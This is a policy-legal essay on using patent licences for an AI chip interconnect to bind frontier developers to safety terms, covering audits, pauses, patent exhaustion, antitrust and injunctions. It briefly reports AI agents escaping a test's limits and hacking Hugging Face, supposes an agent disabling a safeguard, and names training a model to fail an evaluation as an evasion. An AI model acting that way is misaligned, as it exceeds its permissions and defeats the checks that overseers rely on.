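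A better licence term specifies an act, the event that triggers it, a deadline and the records that would prove a breach. Anthropic came close to this standard in November 2026, when it promised that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. An arbitrator could count the days and search research logs for the model's name, although the parties might still argue about which models advance the frontier.

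A precise term can still be weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic also calls the waiting period an experiment, so the company can end it whenever it likes, which a licensee could not do if its licence required the wait.

### Five obligations an arbitrator could apply

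The costs below are for the developer in the earlier example, which spends $15 billion a year on compute and gains at most $450 million a year from the licence.

| Obligation | Sample term | Evidence of a breach | Cost to the developer | Easiest way to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer will publish the capabilities at which it will add safeguards, and will add them before it uses a model with those capabilities. | Test results and release dates that contradict the published text | Small, since leading developers already publish frameworks | Write a framework too loose to break |
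| Outside evaluation | The developer will give an approved evaluator 30 days with the finished model before anyone outside the company can use it. | Access logs, or a complaint from the evaluator | About $20 million in fees, plus any delay to the release | Hand over an early version and keep changing the model |
| Safety compute | The developer will spend at least 8 percent of its compute each quarter on the research topics in an attached list. | Data-centre records of which jobs ran and for which team | $150 million a year for each percentage point above its present share | Relabel product work as safety research |
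| Incident reports | The developer will report within 72 hours any case in which a model enters a computer system without permission. | Logs, a victim's account or a whistleblower | Staff time, embarrassment and possible lawsuits | Stop looking for incidents |
| Pause | If the evaluator finds that a model can do an agreed list of tasks, the developer will start no larger training run for 60 days. | The evaluator's finding, then records of power and compute | Possibly more than the licence is worth | Train the model to fail the test |

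A framework is the easiest of these to ask for, and it would probably change the least. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, so the licence would mainly make the licensor a second enforcer. A published framework can also be poorly reasoned. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey that Anthropic cited had too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

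Outside evaluation would add more, because developers can often avoid it at present. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The following month it published its own standards for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), including that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The intermediary should therefore choose and pay the evaluator, perhaps out of royalties.

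Testing a model just before release may be too late. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), which proposes that governments license AI developers, calls for regular evaluations during training as well as before release, because a rival state could steal a dangerous model before its release. A licence for a chip link suits this approach, because developers use the link most during training. The licence must also settle what happens if the evaluator finds something alarming. The developer may release the model anyway if the evaluator can only write a report, but may refuse a licence that lets the evaluator block the release, because the delay could be of any length.

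A licence that set a minimum share of compute for safety research would need to define safety research, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. It would also need to specify the total against which the share is measured. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI had disbanded the team by the time *Fortune* reported, a year later, that it had never received that compute. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's total compute would have shrunk with every new data centre, because the promise covered only compute secured by 2023.

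Of the five, incident reporting probably achieves the most relative to the burden it imposes. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British minister for AI, asks what reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether they are adequate. In this case the victim was an outside company that could notice the intrusion. A contractual duty to report would help most with incidents that nobody outside would notice, such as an agent disabling a safeguard on the developer's own network.

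If the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the moment a developer learns of an incident, the developer benefits from not looking for incidents. The licence could instead count the 72 hours from when the developer's logs first show the incident, and require the developer to keep those logs. It should also punish late reports much more severely than the incidents themselves, or staff will hesitate to write anything down.

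A pause would do the most to slow a race, but the word has several meanings. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described this correctly, but Johnson reported it as a six-week delay to a model's release. Anthropic had separately held back some releases and restricted its own staff's use of one model. A licence that required a pause would have to specify whether it applied to pretraining, release or internal use.

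The announcement offers some evidence that a pause can do a developer little harm. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to other projects, such as alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, whereas a licence could require a pause just as a rival was about to release a better model.

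### How Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI

A pause needs a trigger, and developers have a lot of money at stake in whether that trigger has occurred. Microsoft and OpenAI had the same problem for years, because under their agreement Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019 to its end.

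When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is reasonable as a statement of ambition, but a judge would find it very hard to apply, because they would have to decide which work was valuable and how much of it made up "most". TechRadar describes the AGI clause as a vague trigger that only OpenAI could invoke. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute the declaration.

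The companies then tried a financial definition. According to documents that *The Information* reported in December 2024, their 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was more concrete, though someone would still have had to judge how much a system was able to earn. It would have made a poor safety trigger, because the profit a system can generate doesn't show how dangerous it is.

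In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue also depended on the panel's decision. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before the panel confirmed it, Microsoft had to stay within limits on compute.

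The panel's job was to check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. This protected Microsoft from a premature claim, but a safety licensor has the opposite worry, that the developer will reach the threshold and not declare it. A safety licence would therefore need to give the evaluator or the licensor the power to start a check.

The companies said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process remained the same. Two months later they replaced the trigger with dates. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies.

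A safety licensor could tie some terms to dates, such as an outside evaluation every six months regardless of what the developer's models can do. A pause is different because it is meant to respond to danger, and nobody knows in advance when that danger will arise.

Anthropic's recent reports show how hard it can be to tell whether such a trigger has been reached. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version, where it put the most likely figure just below two and added that a higher one was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, so if a licence had required a pause at two, the parties would have been arguing over a difference of 0.03.

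Anthropic's own policy also contains an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A pause tied to this threshold might therefore have stopped training when both thought the immediate danger was small. Stopping that soon may be right for an early warning, but a developer would resent it.

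Since measurements like these will always be uncertain, the licence should state who has the burden of proof. It could require a pause unless the developer shows that the true figure has less than a 10 percent chance of being above two. METR later estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer with that result would have to pause under this rule, but could carry on if the licensor had to prove that the figure was above two.

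### What METR could see and what it could publish

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside look yet at an AI developer's research. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the team saw data on training methods and compute, the test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

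METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. But readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

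A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

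An intermediary would have an even harder time getting such evidence, because its other licensees would be the competitors that Anthropic does not want to help, and the evidence could leak to them. The licence could instead give an independent auditor access to everything and let it tell the intermediary only whether the developer had kept each term, broken it or withheld too much for the auditor to know. If the developer disputed a finding, the auditor would show the evidence to an arbitrator in private. The licence should treat a refusal to supply records as a breach, because otherwise developers could avoid a finding of breach by withholding them.

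Auditing is also easier when the question is simple. METR was trying to estimate how fast a company's research was advancing, and the answer depended on the company's most valuable secrets. An auditor checking whether an evaluator had a model for 30 days needs two dates and proof that the evaluator tested the same model the developer released. This is a strong reason to prefer narrow obligations, even if broader ones would cover more of what matters.

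The licence should also specify in advance what a developer may redact. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October for METR researchers working inside the company, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, as Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A licensor could copy most of these terms but would want to remove any redaction category broad enough to hide a breach.

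No audit right gives an auditor certainty, though. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage its work (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR could compare the two and judge what the public was missing, but it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic had invited that review, whereas a developer that came to regret its licence would have a motive to mislead. The auditor would therefore want to take some records directly from the data centre, interview staff without managers present and protect anyone who reported a breach.

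### Sanctions short of termination

Suppose the auditor reports a breach. A licence could provide for sanctions that become more severe if the developer does not comply:

1. The intermediary sends a notice and gives the developer a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to put things right. This works for a missing report. It works badly for a model that the developer has already released without an evaluation, particularly if anyone can download it.
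2. The royalty rises until the developer complies. The parties could set a high standard royalty and offer a discount for each safety term the developer keeps, so that a breach costs it the discount.
3. The developer pays a sum agreed in advance. American courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to prove, but they will not enforce a penalty. The cost of commissioning the evaluation that the developer skipped would be easier to defend than a figure chosen to hurt.
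4. The intermediary suspends permission for new training runs, while the developer continues to serve customers with its existing models.
5. The intermediary terminates the licence.

Financial penalties have to be large to deter a breach that is hard to detect. Suppose a developer could save $150 million a year by relabelling one percentage point of its compute as safety research, and the auditor would catch it one time in three. Cheating would pay unless the penalty was at least $450 million, which is the most the licence could be worth to the developer in a year. Even a developer that intended to comply might refuse to agree to that penalty, because the auditor could wrongly find it in breach. The intermediary would do better to spend money on detection. If the auditor caught nine cases in ten, a penalty of about $167 million would be enough.

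### When a breach becomes infringement

Suspending or terminating a licence has legal force only if the developer would infringe the owner's rights by carrying on without it. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* and *MDY v. Blizzard*, the cases about model-train software and World of Warcraft bots, suggest which safety terms could automatically end the developer's permission if breached.

The credit requirement in *Jacobsen* set terms for copying and distributing the files, which copyright reserves to the owner, but the ban on bots in *MDY* didn't restrict any act reserved in this way. The *MDY* court worried that, without this distinction, software companies could turn any behaviour they disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on users avoiding it.

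By that reasoning, the pause is the strongest of the five obligations. The licence could exclude any training run begun within 60 days of the trigger, and a developer that started one would be using the patented link without permission. This assumes that selling the chips did not end the patent owner's rights over them. Requiring an evaluation before release is less straightforward, because the developer has finished training by the time it releases the model. The licence would also have to cover serving customers, and let the developer use the link to run a model for them only after an evaluation. A developer that served its customers from machines that don't use the link would escape this condition.

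The duties to publish a framework, report incidents and devote compute to safety all concern conduct other than using what is licensed, so they would probably be covenants. The intermediary might get round this by tying the royalty to compliance. The court in *MDY* treated payment as a special case, suggesting that a licensee who stops paying but keeps using the work may infringe, even though paying has nothing to do with copying. If a late incident report raised the royalty and the developer refused to pay the increase, the intermediary could argue that the developer was now infringing. No court has approved this for a safety term, and a judge might treat the increase as a disguised penalty.

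*Jacobsen* also shows that winning the argument about conditions may not bring an immediate result. In 2009, after the case returned to the trial court, the judge again refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not provided evidence of actual harm. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and stop using the files.

### Why a developer might not believe the threat to terminate

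Termination would hurt a developer most once it had built its data centres around the link. But it would also hurt the intermediary, which would lose that developer's royalties. The developer's safety duties would end just when it had shown that it needed watching. Customers who had done nothing wrong might lose a service they relied on, and the university might ask why its invention was no longer in use. A developer that knew this would expect the intermediary to accept a smaller remedy, and could break the less important terms with little fear.

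As far as anyone outside the deal knows, Duke never cancelled Athena's licence over the Alzheimer's test, even though a Duke official had complained repeatedly. Microsoft and OpenAI had a term that would have ended most of Microsoft's rights at once. They rewrote it several times, then dropped it without ever using it.

The intermediary could make its threats more believable by keeping the penalties small and automatic. If the auditor's finding automatically raised the royalty, nobody at the intermediary would have to choose between confronting a large company and ignoring the finding. Suspending only new training runs would not affect customers, but would still matter to a developer in a race. The licence could also keep safety duties in force after the permission ended, so that a developer that lost its licence would still have to report incidents involving any model it had trained with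 the link.

Having several licensees would also help, because the intermediary would not depend on one of them for all its income. If it had five, it could afford to lose one, and the other four would be watching to see whether it enforced the licence.

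## Which laws limit the conditions a licensor can impose?

A developer that wanted to get out of a safety licence it had signed would probably first challenge the terms covering chips it had bought, because it may never have needed a patent licence to use them.

### What a chip sale does to the patent

Under the rule of patent exhaustion, an authorised sale ends the patent owner's rights over the item sold. The leading case is *Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008). LG had licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used LG's patents, and required Intel to warn customers that they had no permission to combine the chips with other companies' parts. Quanta combined them anyway, and LG sued. The Supreme Court ruled against LG because the licence let Intel sell to anyone, and the warning did not change that. The Court also held that a sale can exhaust a patent on a method, so LG lost its rights under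 its patents on what the chips did as well as those on the chips themselves.

The Supreme Court went further in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), holding that a sale exhausts the patent "regardless of any restrictions the patentee purports to impose" (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales*, 2017). Lexmark had sold discounted toner cartridges to customers who promised to use them once and return them. Impression bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The restrictions might still be enforceable under contract law, but Lexmark's contracts were with its customers, not with Impression.

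If the intermediary licensed a chip maker without restrictions, and the chip maker sold an AI developer chips containing the link, the intermediary could no longer enforce the patent on the link against that developer. The licence could still forbid new training runs during a pause, but a developer that started one would only be breaking a contract, and a company that bought the chips second-hand would not be bound by that contract.

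The intermediary can partly solve this by licensing the chip maker to sell only to developers that have signed the safety licence. It could then sue over a sale to anyone else. In *General Talking Pictures*, the 1938 amplifier case, the Supreme Court let the patent owner sue even the cinema company, which had knowingly bought amplifiers that the manufacturer was not licensed to sell to it.

But this protection ends with the sale. When a manufacturer sells in line with its licence, the sale is authorised and exhausts the patent, as Jackson Walker notes in a summary of *Lexmark*. A developer could therefore sign, take delivery and then drop its safety work without infringing the patent. The intermediary could still tell the chip maker not to fill that developer's next order, but this would not deter a developer that had just finished a data centre and did not need more chips soon.

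The chip maker could lease the chips instead, because patent exhaustion depends on a sale, though a court might treat a lease that lasted as long as the chips as a sale. The intermediary could also hold a separate patent on the whole training system. LG's patents were exhausted because Intel's parts contained everything inventive in the patents. A patent on a new way of connecting thousands of chips might still be enforceable after the chips are sold, because the chips alone would not contain the invention.

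Selling the chips abroad would not preserve the owner's patent rights over them in the United States, because an authorised foreign sale also exhausts American patents, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Supreme Court Sets New Rules for Patent Exhaustion Doctrine*. In Europe, however, only a sale within the European Economic Area exhausts a patent, so an owner could in principle still use its European patent to control chips first sold in Taiwan and then shipped to a data centre in Finland.

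### Terms that reach beyond the patent

A developer accused of infringement can also plead patent misuse. If a court agrees, it will not enforce the patent against anyone until the owner has abandoned the misuse and its effects have worn off. In *Morton Salt v. Suppiger* (1942), the patent owner leased its machines for salting canned food only to canners that bought its salt tablets. Since 1988, this practice, called tying, has counted as patent misuse only if the owner has market power. An intermediary that controlled something every developer needed would probably have market power.

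A safety condition would be tying only if it made the developer buy something it did not want, such as an evaluation from one firm that the intermediary had picked. Being expensive to meet would not be enough. If the intermediary paid the evaluator itself, the tying objection would mostly disappear.

Conditions are harder to defend when they reach beyond the licensed technology. In *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969), the Supreme Court held that an owner misuses its patents by insisting on royalties for products that do not use them. A developer could similarly object to a licence for one chip link that dictated how the developer tested every model, including those trained on other hardware. The Court allowed such royalties where both sides found them convenient, so the intermediary could offer a choice between terms that cover only models trained with the link and broader terms at a lower royalty.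 It should not forbid developers to design a rival link. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright of a software company that had barred licensees for 99 years from writing competing programs.

A licensor may also be unable to enforce conditions after its patent expires. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), Marvel had agreed to pay the inventor of a Spider-Man toy 3 percent of sales with no end date. The US Supreme Court held that he could not collect royalties for sales after the patent expired. It suggested several lawful alternatives, such as running royalties until the last patent in a package expires, or charging for trade secrets as well. No court has decided whether the rule covers a safety duty, but a developer would argue that the duty, like a royalty, was given in exchange for the licence. Patents last long enough that this will rarely matter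 for AI. EU law is less strict, because under *Ottung v. Klee* (1989) royalties can continue after expiry if the licensee is free to end the agreement.

### Qualcomm's "no licence, no chips" policy

Qualcomm, the company the forum proposal uses as its model, has already defended its methods against an antitrust suit. It owns many standard-essential patents, which cover technology needed to follow a common standard set by a standards body. It also sells modem chips, which connect phones to the network. According to the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), it had over 90 percent of the market for one type of modem chip from 2006 to 2016.

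Qualcomm licenses phone makers, not rival chip makers. If it licensed a rival, the rival's chip sales would exhaust Qualcomm's patents, and phone makers would have little reason to pay. Instead, it lets rivals use the patents free of charge if they report details of their sales and promise not to sell chips to unlicensed phone makers. Qualcomm's own chip sales would exhaust the patents too, so it refuses to sell chips to any phone maker without a licence, a policy known as "no license, no chips".

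The Federal Trade Commission sued Qualcomm in January 2017, arguing that it was using its power over chips to extract excessive royalties and that these amounted to a surcharge on rivals' chips. For illustration, suppose the patents are worth $5 a phone, but phone makers agree to pay $9 because they need Qualcomm's chips. A phone maker that buys a rival's $20 chip then pays $29 instead of $25. It pays the same extra $4 if it buys from Qualcomm, but Qualcomm can afford to cut its chip price to compensate.

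After a ten-day trial, the district court agreed with the commission and banned Qualcomm's main licensing practices worldwide. The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2020. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license rival chip makers, and that its policy was "chip supplier neutral" because phone makers owed the same royalty whichever chips they used. High royalties alone did not make the policy unlawful. The court treated their reasonableness as a question for patent law, according to Goodwin's *No License, No Chips, No Problem* (2020).

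Cotter (2020) argues in *Two Errors in the Ninth Circuit’s Qualcomm Opinion* that the court failed to understand how Qualcomm's licensing practices affected competition in chips. The surcharge example supports this criticism, since a royalty that looks neutral can still favour the company that collects it. The objection would apply less to an intermediary that made no chips, because it would have no rival chip makers to weaken.

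The ruling helps an intermediary that wants to copy Qualcomm's agreements with rival chip makers. The intermediary could let every manufacturer use the link free, provided that each sold only to developers with a safety licence. It should impose the same condition on all of them, because a scheme that burdened only one manufacturer's customers would not be neutral. It should also make a separate agreement with each manufacturer, because an agreement among competing chip makers not to supply someone could be an illegal boycott.

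Other countries may not follow the Ninth Circuit. In 2016, South Korea's competition authority fined Qualcomm about $850 million over its licensing practices, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023. In the EU, a dominant company's refusal to license can be unlawful in exceptional circumstances, and safety is hard to use as a justification. Hilti, which makes nail guns, argued that it had shut out other companies' nails because they were dangerous, but an EU court ruled in 1991 that dealing with dangerous products was a matter for the authorities. Hilti sold nails itself, though, so its safety argument was less credible than the same argument would be from an intermediary that sells no products.

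### Does a safety condition harm competition?

American courts judge most licence terms by the rule of reason. The challenger must first show that a term substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing output. Showing that it raises one developer's costs is not enough. If the challenger shows harm to competition, the licensor can argue that the term also benefits competition, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive term would have achieved the same benefit. A duty to commission an evaluation or report incidents would probably pass this test easily.

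A pause is harder to defend, because its purpose is to make developers produce less for a time. A court may not be able to accept the obvious justification, that racing to build AI is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An intermediary would do better to argue that testing gives customers a more reliable product, but this would justify only as much delay as the testing needed.

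The antitrust risk is greatest if developers agree to the pause together. Courts judge a licence between an owner and one user under the rule of reason, but they can condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without considering its benefits. The intermediary's involvement would not necessarily protect the developers. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouses. Each agreed because its rivals were doing the same, and in 2000 an appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had conspired with one another.

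This resembles the delay clause that takes effect only when all the leading developers have signed. Each developer would sign knowing that its rivals would slow down too, and a court could treat that as evidence of an agreement between them. If each developer signed on terms that did not depend on the others, the antitrust risk would be much lower, but developers would also be much less willing to accept a delay.

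A duty to disclose what unreleased models can do raises a similar problem, because competitors who exchange plans for future products risk an antitrust investigation. Publishing test results would be safer than sharing them privately among licensees.

The developers and the intermediary could ask the Justice Department for a letter like the one the fifteen universities received for their joint licensing programme. The letter would tell them whether the department intended to sue, but would not stop a customer or a rival from suing. Only legislation could give them full protection.

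Developers might also want to negotiate the licence as a group. According to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission has proposed to protect some negotiating groups from competition law if they are open, voluntary and careful about sharing information. The US Justice Department has criticised Europe's approval of such groups as close to endorsing a "buyers' cartel".

### Paying the court instead of obeying the licence

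Even if a developer infringes and has no defence, a court may let it continue. The Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) governs this. MercExchange owned a patent on an online marketplace and had tried to license it to eBay. A jury found that eBay infringed, and the appeals court applied its general rule that a winning patent owner gets an injunction. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. An owner now has to show four things:

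- It has suffered an irreparable injury.
- Money would not adequately compensate for that injury.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

In the opinions, available online from WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), the Court said that university researchers who prefer to license their inventions may still be able to pass the test for an injunction. But four justices added that some firms use the threat of an injunction as "undue leverage in negotiations", and that damages may be enough in such cases. A safety intermediary would also want the injunction for leverage, though to obtain safety work rather than high fees.

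Since then courts have granted fewer injunctions, and licensing companies have found them especially hard to get. But in 2007 a Texas judge granted one to CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, over a patent on wireless networking, partly because infringement damaged its reputation and its ability to fund research. An appeals court sent part of the case back over the patent's validity in 2008, and the parties later settled.

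A court that refuses an injunction can order the infringer to pay a continuing royalty, which amounts to a licence without safety conditions. Let R be the royalty a court would set. With p as the intermediary's own royalty and C as the cost of the safety conditions, a developer that expected to lose in court would still prefer the licence only if

p + C ≤ R

In the earlier example, the link was worth $450 million a year to the developer. If the court split that value evenly, R would be $225 million. The developer would still accept a $20 million audit, but it would refuse to delay a model at a cost of $425 million. It might just have accepted that delay if the alternative had been to give up the link. Instead, it would keep the link, pay R and release the model on time.

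Courts sometimes raise the rate for a company that knowingly keeps infringing. If the judge doubled it to $450 million, a free licence with the delay would again be cheaper. But a developer that thought the patent had a 50% chance of being cancelled would count only half of R.

The intermediary's pricing would affect what it could win in court. If it granted licences in return for safety work alone, it would struggle to prove that a reasonable royalty was high. If it charged a high standard royalty with discounts for safety, it could claim more money, but the developer would argue that money was adequate compensation and an injunction was unnecessary. An intermediary that most wanted an injunction should never grant a licence for money alone.

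### The government's push for more injunctions

The US government has been trying to help patent owners that make no products. On 24 June 2025 the Justice Department and the patent office filed a statement in *Radian Memory Systems v. Samsung*, a Texas case in which Radian, a licensing company, sought an injunction before trial. They took no position on whether Radian should get one, according to Ballard Spahr (2025), but urged the court to give more weight to the difficulty of calculating damages. Mondaq's *Second Time's the Charm* reports that they also argued that infringement can irreparably harm a licensing company by weakening its control over licence terms. A licensor that imposes safety conditions could make a similar argument.

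The court never ruled on this argument. Radian withdrew its request within weeks, according to RPX's *Motion Drawing US Government’s Interest in Expanding Access to Injunctive Relief Has Been Withdrawn* (2025), and the case later settled.

The government tried again in February 2026 in *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd.*, before the same judge in the Eastern District of Texas, Rodney Gilstrap. A jury had awarded Collision, another company that makes no products, more than $445 million over four patents. In May the judge refused an injunction. The ruling is still partly encouraging, because he rejected the idea that such a company can never suffer irreparable harm. He found that Collision had suffered such harm by losing the chance to get its design into Samsung's phones, and that money was an inadequate remedy.

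Collision failed on the other two factors because it named no specific hardship it would suffer without an injunction and offered only a general argument that enforcing patents serves the public. A safety intermediary could make a better case by asking the court to forbid only new training runs, so the developer's customers could keep using its existing models. It could also present evidence that the safety work the developer skipped would have protected the public. The developer would reply that its customers were waiting for a better model, and that Congress, not a patent owner, should decide what safety requires.

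Judge Gilstrap also noticed that Collision had told the jury that Samsung had no good alternative to the patented technology, but later told him that Samsung could easily stop using it. Rich (2026) sees this as a dilemma for any patent owner that makes no products. A lack of alternatives raises damages, but it also means an injunction would hurt the infringer more, which weighs against granting one. The dilemma would be acute for the intermediary, because its bargaining power depends on the link being much better than the substitute.

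Rich expects that it will be "nearly impossible" for other such owners to win an injunction without the government's support. Collision has asked the Federal Circuit to reverse the decision (Law360, *Federal Circuit Told Injunction Against Samsung Is Warranted*). In September, a computer industry association told the court that Collision wanted an injunction only as "a bargaining tool" (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Joins Amicus Brief in Samsung Patent Case*). In November, Mullin (2026) argued in *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power* that a patent on one feature should not let its owner threaten a whole product line.

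Congress could settle the matter by passing the RESTORE Act. The bill would make courts presume that an owner who wins an infringement case should get a permanent injunction unless the infringer shows otherwise, according to Fenwick's *Reassessing Irreparable Harm*. Its supporters say that *eBay* discouraged innovation, but Comparative Patent Remedies' *Helmers and Love on Injunctions and Venture Capital* (2026) reports that a study of venture-backed start-ups found only modest and mixed effects.

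With an injunction before trial, the intermediary would avoid years of waiting, but an owner that gets one usually has to provide security in case it loses. In another Texas case, over televisions, Samsung asked for a $1 billion bond if the judge granted an injunction, according to Law360's *Samsung Seeks $1B Bond If Pictiva's Injunction Bid Granted*. Few non-profits or public benefit companies could provide that much.

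### Two places where *eBay* does not apply

The US International Trade Commission can block imports of infringing goods, and the Federal Circuit held in 2010 that it does not have to apply the *eBay* test. If a developer copied the link into a chip of its own design and had it made in Taiwan, the intermediary could ask the commission to stop the chips at the border. The intermediary would have to show that an American industry exists around the patent, but substantial investment in licensing can count as one. The commission must also consider the public interest, and the president can overrule it, as the Obama administration did in 2013 over some Apple products. The Federal Circuit held in 2015 that the commission has no power over electronic transmissions, so it could not keep out a model that the developer had trained abroad.

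Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and covers 18 EU countries, grants injunctions almost automatically when a patent owner wins. Nearly half of its plaintiffs are based in the United States, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe* (2026). Fusco and Sterzi want the court to look more closely at each case, partly because an injunction can give an owner bargaining power far beyond the value of its invention. For now, an intermediary with European patents could make a much stronger threat there than in Texas. But an injunction would apply only in the countries the patent covered, and most leading developers could train elsewhere.

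### Promises to license on fair terms

If an intermediary's link became an industry standard, every developer would need it, but standards bodies generally require owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Qualcomm, for example, promised one such body that its essential patents would be "available to all applicants" on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In another case, the Ninth Circuit held that an owner bound by such a promise cannot refuse to license a manufacturer that commits to paying the reasonable rate. A developer would cite that rule to demand a licence at the reasonable rate without the safety conditions.

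The intermediary could reply that an audit applied equally to everyone is a reasonable term, but no leading case settles whether it is. Showing the standards body the safety conditions before it adopted the link would be safer, although the body might then choose a different link.

An earlier owner of a patent may already have promised to license it on certain terms. National Semiconductor once told a standards body that it would license a networking technology to anyone for a one-time fee of $1,000. N-Data, a later owner of the patents, demanded more, but a 2008 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission held it to the original offer. An intermediary should therefore ask a university which standards bodies its researchers have worked with. AI companies face disputes over such patents too. Steptoe reports that KeeeX has sued OpenAI in the Unified Patent Court over a patent that KeeeX says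 is essential to a standard for tracing the origin of images and other content.

In the United States, an owner that breaks such a promise usually faces a contract claim, as the Ninth Circuit said of Qualcomm. In the EU, a dominant owner that seeks an injunction against a willing licensee may also break competition law under *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015).

### Government work and foreign data centres

The US government can use any American patent without the owner's permission. Under a statute called section 1498, the owner can sue only the government, in a special court, and only for reasonable compensation. The statute also protects contractors that use the invention for the government with its authorisation or consent. A developer that refused the safety conditions could therefore use any patented invention for such work, whereas the Bayh–Dole Act's free licence and march-in rights apply only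 to federally funded inventions. Selling the resulting model to the public would risk a patent suit, because the developer would then be using the invention for itself.

Many countries have a general law that lets a private company demand a compulsory licence. The United States does not, although it has narrow ones in fields such as nuclear energy. In 2017 Germany's highest civil court let Merck keep selling an HIV drug despite another company's patent, because some patients needed that particular drug. A developer could ask a German court for similar treatment, but it would have to show that its use of the link was in the public interest, and wanting to avoid safety tests would not help its case.

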